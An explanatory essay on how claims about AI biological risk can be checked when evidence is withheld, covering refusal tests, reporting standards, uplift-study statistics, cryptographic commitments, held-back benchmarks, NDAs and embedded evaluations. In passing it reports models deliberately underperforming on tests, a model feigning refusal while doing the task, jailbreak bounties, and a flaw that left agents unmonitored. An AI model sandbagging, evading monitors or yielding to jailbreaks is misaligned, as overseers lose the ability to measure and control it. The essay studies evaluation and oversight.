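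Showing officials everything in private has a different weakness because officials leave. By April 2026, three years after the White House demonstration, several leading biosecurity experts had left the executive branch and nobody had replaced them, according to the *Times*. Requests for federal biodefence money had fallen by nearly half in a year. A White House official replied that the administration still had staff working on biodefence. Those staff could look up the tobacco papers in a library, but they could not look up the contents of Esvelt's box.

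### Facts that are safe to print

Critics can put pressure on companies with facts about how they behave, which are mostly useless to an attacker.

Refusal rates are one example. The *Times* mentions a report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions. That finding names a company and compares it with its competitors without revealing any of the questions. SecureBio's refusal test shows how to measure refusals fairly. Its 542 prompts include some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. Without the second kind, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to biologists.

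Even a fair refusal rate can mislead, because a model may say it can't help and then largely do the task anyway, as SecureBio found GPT-5.5 sometimes did. SecureBio showed this by printing one of the model's replies with the dangerous words replaced by bracketed descriptions such as "dual-use objective". Readers can see the failure without learning anything about the task, and the reply is more vivid than a percentage. Esvelt could probably do the same with some of the chats he has withheld.

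Critics can also safely report that a safety test is missing. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a warning by researchers from six universities that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments. A list of the untested models would put more pressure on their makers than this general warning does. The list might lead a skilled attacker to a model with weak safeguards, but it would contain no instructions for using that model.

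Critics can begin to accuse a company of breaking its promises without any secret evidence. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and quoted their pledges to stop or delay development if the risks became too great, according to IBTimes UK's *Sanders Warns AI Bosses To 'Stand by Your Words'*. Anyone can check the quotations. But Sanders also had to argue that it was time to stop, and Meta's pledge, for example, applied only to a critical risk that it couldn't reduce. Whether a model poses such a risk depends on test results, and the company holds most of them.

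Critics can also publish how long a problem has lasted. After the *Times* got ChatGPT to discuss the virus from the White House demonstration, a critic could write "About three years later, it still works", which is damaging but reveals neither the virus nor the jailbreak. Those three years aren't quite a repair time, because nobody has said when OpenAI first learned of that particular weakness. Mindgard's 47 days with Moonshot is a clearer example, because Mindgard published the date of its private report.

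These facts mostly show that a company was careless, and its product may still be harmless. They are most persuasive when a critic has another reason to think the product is dangerous, such as a high score on the virology test.

### When no disaster follows

If critics warn of an attack for years but show little evidence, and no attack comes, people may stop believing them. The *Times* notes that there have been "perennial warnings" about biological weapons without a major catastrophe.

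A quiet period often says less about a warning than people think. Suppose a critic believes there is a 1% chance of a major AI-assisted attack each year, and a sceptic believes it is 0.1%. The chance of ten years without an attack is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if the critic is right, and about 99% if the sceptic is. A reader who started out undecided between them should then give the critic this chance of being right:

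0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

Ten years without an attack have barely changed the reader's mind. If the critic had claimed a 30% chance each year, the same calculation would leave the reader about 3% confident in the claim. So a critic can stay credible through a long quiet period after stating a low probability, but not after implying that an attack is imminent.

Few warnings include a number. Hassan said that, without action by Congress, an AI-assisted attack was a question of "when — not if". She gave no date, so a year without an attack could not prove her wrong, but each such year may make her warning less convincing.

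Experts, at least, still take warnings about AI seriously. Bettelheim and Owens report a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security specialists, in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of a biological weapon or would within two to three years. These specialists are unusually well informed, and some have access to information that the public doesn't, so the survey is weak evidence of what newspaper readers think.

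Early warnings can also now be compared with measurements. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with AI and plans written with only the internet, but its own 2025 trials found a large difference. Warnings made in 2023 about that year's models were probably wrong, while warnings about later models have better support. A critic who said only that she had seen something terrifying can't show which models she meant.

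Publishing results that weaken the warning may help too. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people and saw no sign that Claude helped them. It reported this in the same article that explained its stricter safeguards, and added that the people without Claude had done surprisingly well. Outside critics could also report unalarming results, including how often a chatbot refused or gave a useless answer, without worrying about helping an attacker.

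## Can a claim be checked when its evidence is withheld?

A test score is safe to publish, but a reader who sees only the score has to trust whoever calculated it. Developers and their critics both ask for this trust when they withhold details about biological weapons. Some of those details would help an attacker, and many of the same details would help an outsider find a mistake.

### What developers leave out of their reports

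In June 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI reviewed what eight developers had published about their tests for biological risk. Anthropic had described ten kinds of test for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Google DeepMind and Meta had published less. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they ran such tests.

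When a developer uses a published benchmark, readers can usually look up some of the questions. Developers' private tests are much harder to judge. Ho and Berg give the example of Anthropic's trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude. People who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. The scale may go higher, but Anthropic published neither its range nor the grading rules.

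Publishing the grading rules might be dangerous, because they would list what a good plan contains, but publishing the range of the scale is harmless. Ho and Berg found other omissions that seemed to protect nobody, such as who had tried to get dangerous answers out of a model and whether the testers had tried hard enough. They thought fear of information hazards was "unlikely to be the full story". A developer also has an incentive to test lightly or report little, since an alarming result means extra safety work. Ho and Berg didn't show that any company had acted on this incentive. They largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to tighten its safeguards, but complained that they could do little except take the companies' word.

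In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard that would make such omissions easier to spot. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies, and produced a checklist for developers who report chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers are expected to state how many questions the test had, which version of the model took it, how the graders worked, how human experts scored and what result would have changed their conclusion. The checklist covers only the reporting, so a complete report of a useless test could still do well.

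STREAM also has a rule for hazardous details. The developer leaves them out of its report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that third party.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of the same researchers (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, all from spring 2025, before the standard existed, because they were among the most detailed available. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. No report met any of the other seven. For any single test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and the Opus report at most 11 of 23.

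Some of the missing information was already public. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was worrying. Reed and colleagues looked up how human experts had done on the same six tests. Gemini beat them on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison flatters the model.)

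None of the three reports printed a sample question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or said concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Secrecy may explain part of the first two gaps. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Reed and colleagues suggest printing a sample question without the pathogen's name, and they would let a third party vouch for the testing methods. Secrecy probably doesn't explain the third gap, because a sentence such as "we would have raised the risk rating if the model had outscored the experts" gives an attacker no useful information.

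Reed and colleagues helped write the standard they were applying, and they admit that others might grade the reports differently. They showed their assessments to the companies' safety teams before finishing. Their sample is more than a year old, and they thought reports were becoming more detailed.

### A study that outsiders could dispute

OpenAI had published much more about an earlier experiment. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists who used GPT-4 had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Specialists marked the answers out of ten without knowing which came from GPT-4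 users.

The company based each task on a different biological agent so that no participant would learn a complete route to any one weapon. It withheld the full list of tasks and the marking guide as information hazards, but published the average scores, the number of people who scored highly on each task and the statistical tests it had used.

GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said that neither increase was statistically significant. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A researcher who makes many comparisons will therefore get false alarms. OpenAI measured five things on five tasks for two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect at all and the comparisons were independent,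 the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The usual remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a difference counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time. OpenAI made a correction of this kind, and no difference remained significant. It conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested only that, since no correction would have been needed.

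Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based his criticism on that footnote. He argued that the correction is for people who search through many comparisons without a specific hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and a single test of it came out positive. Matthew Walsh (2024) reported the same objection in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and added that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants.

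Marcus seems to be right about the correction, but some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks more biologists reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins landing the same way up, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results are less independent than coin tosses. He also pointed out that on one task four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with only one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 would have succeeded anyway, at least four of those five would end up in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

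Outsiders could have this argument without seeing the secret tasks. They could even criticise the marking, because OpenAI had described the principle behind it without publishing the marking guide. Walsh noticed that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, so a nearly correct answer could score about as badly as a hopeless one. But outsiders still couldn't judge whether the tasks captured the hard parts of a real attack.

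RAND's researchers ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found no significant difference between teams with and without chatbots. They didn't name the chatbots. Walsh pointed out that readers therefore couldn't compare the result with others or tell which kinds of model it applied to.

### Letting another team redo the work

A critic who can't publish her evidence can give it to someone else to reanalyse. The best-known example is the Six Cities study of air pollution, in which Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. They reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on this study, and on a larger one by the American Cancer Society, to set new limits on fine particles. Industry and members of Congress wanted to see the data, but the researchers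 had promised the participants confidentiality.

In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute was a good choice because it typically gets half its money from EPA and half from companies that make vehicles and engines, so both sides of the dispute were paying for it. It appointed a panel of experts who had not worked on the studies, and the panel chose one of 13 applicants, a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

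The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) sets out the terms under which Krewski's team reanalyzed the data. The team worked on secure computers, could not share the original data without the original researchers' consent, and had to return or dispose of its copies afterward. The Harvard researchers supplied data and explanations and could comment on the results, but took no part in the analysis. The institute promised to publish the methods and results in full.

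The team compared a sample of the data with the original records and found a few errors, none of which changed the results much. It repeated the original calculation and found a 28% higher death rate, close to Harvard's 26%. It then tried other methods. When it accounted for the air becoming cleaner during the study, the link between fine particles and deaths became much weaker but remained significant. In the American Cancer Society's data, allowing for sulphur dioxide also weakened the link, which suggested that fine particles were not the only harmful pollutant. The reviewers who checked the team's work warned that no single study of this kind can establish a cause.

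So the public learned how far it could rely on the finding without seeing anyone's medical records, but this took more than three years and did not persuade everybody. In August 2013 the House Science Committee voted to subpoena the data from EPA, and its *Committee Investigation into EPA's Secret Science* accuses the agency of making rules with "undisclosed data". The agency had resisted because the participants had signed confidentiality agreements, according to Physics Today's *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data* (2013). Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* says the findings were costly for power plants that burned fossil fuels, which helps explain why the dispute lasted so long.

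EPA had already given the committee a de-identified version of the Harvard data in 2012, but the committee still wanted data good enough to repeat the study. Arden Pope, one of the original researchers, said such data was extremely hard to provide without letting people identify participants from obituaries, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Expresses Serious Concerns over EPA Subpoena* (2013). Kevin Esvelt has a similar problem with his withheld chats. If he removes everything dangerous from a transcript, the remaining text may no longer show that the chatbot was dangerous.

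A reanalysis of an AI finding could be quicker, because it doesn't require following thousands of people for years. A second team could grade the transcripts without knowing the first team's grades and then, if the developer had kept the tested version available, ask the model the same questions. When the evidence belongs to the developer, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, outsiders need an embedded assessment, in which they work inside the company.

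### Giving the details to people who qualify

With tiered access, anyone who meets certain conditions can see the details, and everyone else gets a summary. A Microsoft team that used AI to design altered versions of dangerous sequences published its work on DNA screening in *Science* in 2025 and left the sensitive data with a third party. A scientist with those data could run the sequences through screening software and count how many get past it, but couldn't tell from the data alone whether the sequences would work as toxins.

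Public confidence in such an arrangement depends on who decides which applicants qualify. The House Science Committee complained that only "a select few" who supported EPA's agenda could analyse the air pollution data. Its Democratic members replied that legitimate researchers already had access. When asked who had been refused, the committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, named two scientists. According to the Democrats' letter, one was acting without his institute's backing, and tobacco companies had paid the other hundreds of thousands of dollars over the years.

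Sceptics with a financial motive often look hardest for errors, and a gatekeeper who admits only friendly researchers will not persuade sceptical readers, although it is easy to sympathise with whoever refused the second man. The holder of an AI critic's evidence would face the same choice if a biologist employed by the criticised company asked to see it. A sensible policy would be to set the conditions for access before the first request arrives, and to publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them. The holder should still turn away applicants who might misuse the material, even if that looks unfair.

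People who are allowed to see the withheld evidence must also be free to say what they found. Under the chemical-plant law, approved researchers could study the accident scenarios but could not publish a national ranking of the plants. Krewski's team had to protect the data but published its conclusions, including those that complicated Harvard's findings. An AI company that lets experts read a transcript but forbids them to comment on it has not made its claim any easier to check.

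STREAM's third-party statement is a form of tiered access with only one reader. It takes much less work, and it suits developers, who publish reports in a hurry. Its value depends on how independent the reader is and how much the statement contains. "The testers followed good practice" is less useful than "we repeated 50 of the tests and got the same score on 46". Epoch AI would trust tests by outside bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and RAND more than the developers' own. But it also found that some outside evaluators had published results without naming the models, so third parties can be too secretive as well.

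### Proving that a document existed

A critic can also prove today that she has a document without letting anybody read it. The invented research group that got correct help from the chatbot Q in 14 of 20 attempts wants to withhold that number until Q's developer has had time to respond, and to show later that it had the number all along.

The group writes 14 and 20 as 1420 and appends a secret three-digit number chosen at random, say 587, to get 1,420,587. It divides this by 9,973 and keeps the remainder, 4,421. It then squares 4,421, divides by 9,973 again, and prints the new remainder, 8,134, in a newspaper.

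Six months later the group reveals the result and its secret number, and anyone can repeat the sums and get 8,134. If the group had changed its result to 15 out of 20 and kept the same secret number, the sums would have produced 5,043. The secret number is there to stop people from guessing the result. Without it, a reader could have tried all 21 possible results, from 0 to 20, and seen which one matched.

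This toy version is easy to cheat. A result of 20 out of 20 with the secret number 098 also produces 8,134, so a dishonest group could search for that combination and reveal the more alarming result. Real cryptographic commitments use a much longer secret number and a function such as SHA-256, which turns a document of any length into one of about 10⁷⁷ possible codes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code.

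A commitment proves that the document existed when the code was published and that nobody has altered it since. The date has to come from a source the group doesn't control, such as a newspaper or a public archive. The commitment doesn't prove that the document is true. The group could have invented its 14 successes or typed both sides of a conversation with Q. The commitments that Anthropic published for flaws found by Mythos Preview have the same limit, because a software maintainer may look at a flaw whose code matches and decide that it is harmless.

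Someone can also cheat with sound cryptography. If the group had published 21 codes, one for each possible result, it could later open the one that suited it and not mention the others. A reader should ask how many codes a critic has published and whether she will open all of them.

Commitments are most useful when the argument is about timing. A developer could commit to the test result that would make it raise a model's risk rating, run the test, and then open the commitment. That would supply one of the items Reed and colleagues could not find in any report, without telling the model's testers beforehand what score the company was hoping for. If Esvelt published codes for his withheld chats, a company couldn't later accuse him of writing the chats after a scandal broke. But the codes wouldn't help him answer a claim that the chats were harmless.

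### Keeping the questions secret and publishing the scores

SecureBio has published results from its virology test but keeps most of the questions private. If the answers leak into a model's training data, the model can do well by memorising them.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes two ways test makers can detect whether a model saw a test in training. One is to put a canary string, an unusual piece of text, in the test files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen those files. The other is to hold back a set of questions that the test maker never shares.

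Suppose a test maker splits 300 questions at random, gives developers 200 of them and keeps 100. A new model then gets 80% of the shared questions right and 55% of the held-back ones. The gap, with its 95% margin of error, is:

25 points ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 25 ± 11 points

A gap that size is unlikely to be chance, so the model was probably trained on the shared questions or on something very close to them. The 55% is the better estimate of its ability. Without the random split, the held-back questions might be harder, which could also explain the gap.

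Held-back questions catch inflated scores, but a developer testing for dangerous abilities may prefer a low score. SecureBio points out that a company could suppress a model's performance on the test while its real abilities kept growing. A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. If it does this on every question, its results will look like those of a model without the ability. Testers can make abilities harder to hide by trying many ways of getting good answers, but the published score won't show how much effort they made.

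The published score can also mislead when someone changes the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer from a list. SecureBio's recommended version, released after OpenAI's report, requires them to find every correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed its format, but few readers would have guessed how much it affected the scores.

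Even if a score is accurate, the public has to trust the test maker's judgement about which questions matter. SecureBio, which makes such tests and has an interest in their reputation, concedes that the link between a score and real harm is poorly understood. It also says that the most realistic tests may have to be entirely private, which would sacrifice outside scrutiny, though sharing the questions with auditors helps a little.

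The case for relying on low scores is stronger. If testers try hard and a model still clearly lacks the knowledge, it probably can't help an attacker who needs that knowledge. But wrongly concluding that a model is safe could be catastrophic, so how much a low score reassures depends on how hard the testers tried. SecureBio leaves individual transcripts out of its ranking of evidence. It thinks they can make better evidence easier to understand but shouldn't replace it.

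### What each method costs

The four methods differ greatly in price and speed. A team of 30 researchers took three years to reanalyze the two air pollution studies, according to the Democrats' letter. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a laboratory uplift study large enough to be reliable. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of the price of developing one.

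| Method | Cost and speed | What it can prove | Whom the public must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reanalysis | Expensive; months or years | The result follows from the evidence and survives other methods | The new team and whoever chose it |
| Tiered access | Moderate, but somebody must keep judging requests | Qualified people can confirm or dispute the claim | Whoever judges the requests |
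| Commitment | Almost free; immediate | The document existed on a date and hasn't changed | Nobody on the date or the wording; the critic on everything else |
| Private questions, public scores | Expensive to build, then cheap and quick to repeat | How different models do on the same questions | The test maker and whoever ran the test |

The choice of check can depend on how much time is available. Outsiders had at most 11 days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, too little for a reanalysis. A critic who found something alarming on the first day could publish a commitment that afternoon and ask one or two outside laboratories to confirm the finding within the week. A regulator deciding whether to ban a product could wait for a full reanalysis, and probably should, because its decision will attract better-funded opponents.

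The methods also work better together. SecureBio suggests running a few good laboratory studies to find out which benchmarks predict their results, so that those cheaper benchmarks can replace the studies each time a company releases a model. A critic with a secret transcript could publish a commitment to it before showing it to reviewers, so that they could be sure they were all reading the same text.

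If the transcript describes a software flaw, she can open the commitment to everyone once the flaw is fixed. If it contains a correct recipe for a pathogen, she could open it only to the reviewers, and the public would have to rely on the reviewers' account of it.

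## Who decides what is left out of a report?

When reviewers write about a critic's secret transcript, someone else may have the right to cut parts of their account before publication. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack inside OpenAI, OpenAI could remove almost any fact that wasn't already public. Other evaluators have kept more control over their reports, and some testers have signed away the right to publish anything. A few governments have also begun to regulate what developers may cut from their own reports.

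### Four reasons for a missing sentence

A writer may leave information out of a report because it could help an attacker, which is why David Relman asked the *Times* not to name a pathogen. The information may also be a trade secret, such as how a developer trained its model, or it may embarrass somebody. In other cases a contract forbids disclosure, as when Relman's confidentiality agreement stopped him from naming the chatbot's maker.

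Few rules allow a sentence to be cut because it is embarrassing, so anyone who cuts one for that reason has to give a different reason, and one is often available. In 2026 METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software mislabel the work of some of the company's own AI agents, so that the work was much less likely to be monitored. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw, a description of it could have helped someone evade the monitoring. The description also revealed something about the company's internal systems and made the company look careless. METR published it. If Anthropic had cut it on security grounds, the stated reason would have been true, but readers couldn't have known whether it was the real one.

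Readers learn even less from a confidentiality clause, which shows only that two parties agreed to keep something private. They may have wanted to withhold information about pathogens, protect trade secrets or avoid bad publicity.

Readers may not know that a sentence is missing. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on embedded assessments that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lacks some of its original supporting context and doesn't mark every omission. A developer can also exclude a subject before the writing begins. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, so there was nothing on that subject to redact. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* criticises the fact that companies often define the scope of outside testing themselves.

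As a partial remedy, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators list what they excluded from a review and explain how the exclusions limit their conclusions. Readers could then at least see how much of the product the evaluators had not examined.

### What testers sign

Developers commonly ask outside testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The clearest public examples are the bounties OpenAI offers to people who get past its biological safeguards.

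In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5, a single prompt that would make the model answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI chose the participants, and its non-disclosure agreement covered "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications in April 2026, cut the number of questions to five but kept the same wording on secrecy.

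In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), accepted applicants "will sign a NDA", but the announcement doesn't specify what the new agreement covers.

There are good reasons to keep the prompts and answers secret. A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards on every restricted subject, and some of the answers might be instructions that work. The bounty also gives skilled people a legal and paid way to attack the safeguards, which OpenAI can then repair.

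The 2025 and April 2026 terms went further because they also covered findings and communications. Under those terms, OpenAI alone could decide whether the public learned, for example, that somebody had beaten the safeguards within two days or that the company had taken four months to reply.

The finder of an ordinary software flaw usually regains the freedom to publish when the vendor's deadline passes. OpenAI's July announcement contains no such date. A critic who expects to find something serious therefore has to choose between the reward and the right to talk about it. If she uses an ordinary account and signs nothing, she can publish a success rate, but researchers who probe models this way risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

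### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

Testing organisations have tried to settle such questions before signing an agreement. Several belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need enough technical access, computing power and time. They also need autonomy over the scope, methods and presentation of the results, so the developer cannot rewrite the conclusions.

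AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, and no developer has to accept it. Adan and colleagues also argue that the standard assumes the evaluator already has access. An organisation that relies on a developer's free computing credits, or hopes to be invited to test the next model, has a reason to avoid findings that might end the relationship, even if its contract gives it complete freedom. METR admitted to feeling some of this pressure with OpenAI.

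SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published a stricter policy. It sends each report to the developer before publication, and the developer may identify confidential business information for removal. But developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio itself judges whether a passage is too dangerous to print. It checks the passage against BioTIER, its refusal test, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both.

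SecureBio also promises to state whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. This may be the most useful rule in the policy, because readers can act on it without learning what was removed. A reader who trusts SecureBio can stop worrying about redactions that it says don't affect the result, and can treat the published conclusion as incomplete if it says that one does.

Under the policy, SecureBio will remove "protected intellectual property", but it may find it hard to dispute a developer's claim that something qualifies, because the developer knows much better than a biosecurity group which of its methods are secret and valuable. SecureBio publishes its own reports only where it considers disclosure appropriate, which leaves it free to publish nothing. No outsider could force it to comply if it broke its rules, but it promises a dated log of changes to the policy, so outsiders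 could at least notice if it dropped a rule.

Canada's AI safety institute gives evaluators more general advice, which is to be as open as possible but to keep back details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

### Evaluators with desks

An embedded evaluator sees far more than someone who tests a model over the Internet, so the agreement on what she may publish matters more. METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. One had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of hearing about it.

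This was a one-off visit by one person, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. METR's public report describes no procedure for raising the alarm if Anthropic refused to fix a weakness. The pilot still shows that a developer can let an outsider find embarrassing faults and describe some of them in public.

In September, after the summer's attacks by AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to hosting an outside team with continuing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Charnock and colleagues report that under his proposal Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to another company, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators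 employee-like access too.

Amodei's limits are much better than the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. But "commercially sensitive" is vague, since almost any bad test result could cost a developer customers. The ban on cutting unfavourable findings is meant to stop developers from using the phrase to hide bad results, and how well it works will depend on who settles disagreements. Both men made their promises in public statements, so an outsider who thinks either company has broken its word can complain but has no contract to enforce.

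Charnock and colleagues, whose paper comes mainly from the research organisation GovAI, recommend a continuous review and, at least every three months, a detailed public report covering the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations that the developer hasn't carried out. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan for acting on the recommendations, with reasons for rejecting any of them.

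Serious concerns would go first to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body if that person didn't resolve them. Charnock and colleagues would eventually like evaluators to be able to take the worst cases to a government, but they think this would be hard to arrange while the reviews are voluntary.

They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings altogether as long as it disclosed the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade nervous companies to take part. It would also give readers more information than it seems to. Suppose that 20 reviews in every 100 find something serious, and that developers block all 20 of those reports plus 8 of the 80 harmless ones, perhaps after disputes over trade secrets. Readers who learn that a developer has blocked a report should then conclude that something serious was probably in it:

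20 / (20 + 8) ≈ 71%

A developer would gain less from blocking a report if it expected readers to take the blocking as a sign of bad findings. But readers can't draw that inference if the developer is also allowed to conceal the review itself. Even a well-informed suspicion doesn't tell anyone what is wrong, so Charnock and colleagues are right to recommend that developers not be able to block findings.

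The promises made in September are already running into practical difficulties. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting company Accenture to create an evaluation practice. They write that tensions over publishing findings threaten the independence of the new embedded evaluations, and they fear that evaluators who work inside developers, on the developers' terms, will end up serving the developers' needs. Kalkar and Chowdhury work for organisations that promote independent evaluation, so they have a stake in how this market develops.

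The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments, provided that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payments that depend on the result. A firm that built its evaluation business in partnership with a developer will have to explain how it meets these conditions.

### Why developers want control

Developers have good reasons to want some control over these reports. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tester with deep access might discover ways past a model's safeguards, or work out details of its design from the probabilities it assigns to different words. A tester who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. One who works in a developer's office might also overhear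 conversations about unrelated projects.

A candid report can also become evidence in a lawsuit. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report on the breach. An AI developer that invites outsiders to describe its failures in writing may be helping people who later sue it. While these reviews are voluntary, a competitor can avoid this risk by refusing them, so the rules can penalise the more open company.

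Evaluators make mistakes, and the developer may be the only party that can spot them. The developer may also know that a weakness described in the report still exists in another product. For these reasons, nearly every proposal lets the developer read a draft before publication.

But most of these worries are about particular facts, and a developer can protect those facts without controlling the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, limits on what notes can leave the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. American law already makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised. The legal risk is harder to remove, and Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept it, since a review that can't uncover anything embarrassing gives the public little assurance.

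Developers also have a selfish reason to accept it. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), argues that outside assessments may build confidence in a company's safety claims. Readers will gain less confidence from an assessment if they suspect the company edited it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, limits what developers can cut from the safety documents it requires them to publish. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The law doesn't list avoiding embarrassment or honoring a private contract as grounds for redaction, so a developer can't justify a cut merely by pointing to its NDA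 with a tester.

Under California's SB 53, a developer that redacts information has to describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the information for five years. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, for a penalty of up to $1 million. A critic who doubts a justification has no right under the law to see the redacted information.

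SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results for each new model, and to explain any redactions. But the writer of a summary chooses what to include, and can leave out a result entirely without explaining why. The law does forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

State officials see some risk information that the public doesn't. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Outsiders can't get these summaries through the state's public records law. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely.

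In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give regulators a full report on the risks of their most capable models. They also agree to publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, but they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signatories must also keep technical documentation for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the Code recommends publishing this documentation but does not require it.

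European regulators may eventually see more than any embedded evaluator has so far. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules that would let the European Commission examine a model's weights and have all the access a developer gives its own employees. That would be a strong check on a developer's excuses for leaving things out, but the public would have to rely on the Commission to report what it found.

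Government testers have their own reasons to leave things out. Thurnherr (2025) explains in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American AI institutes depend on companies' cooperation, and that a company may stop volunteering information if it thinks an institute has shared too much. She also worries that leaked test results could guide malicious people. As with a company's report, an outsider who notices a gap in an institute's report therefore can't easily tell whether the institute is protecting the public or its relationship with a company.

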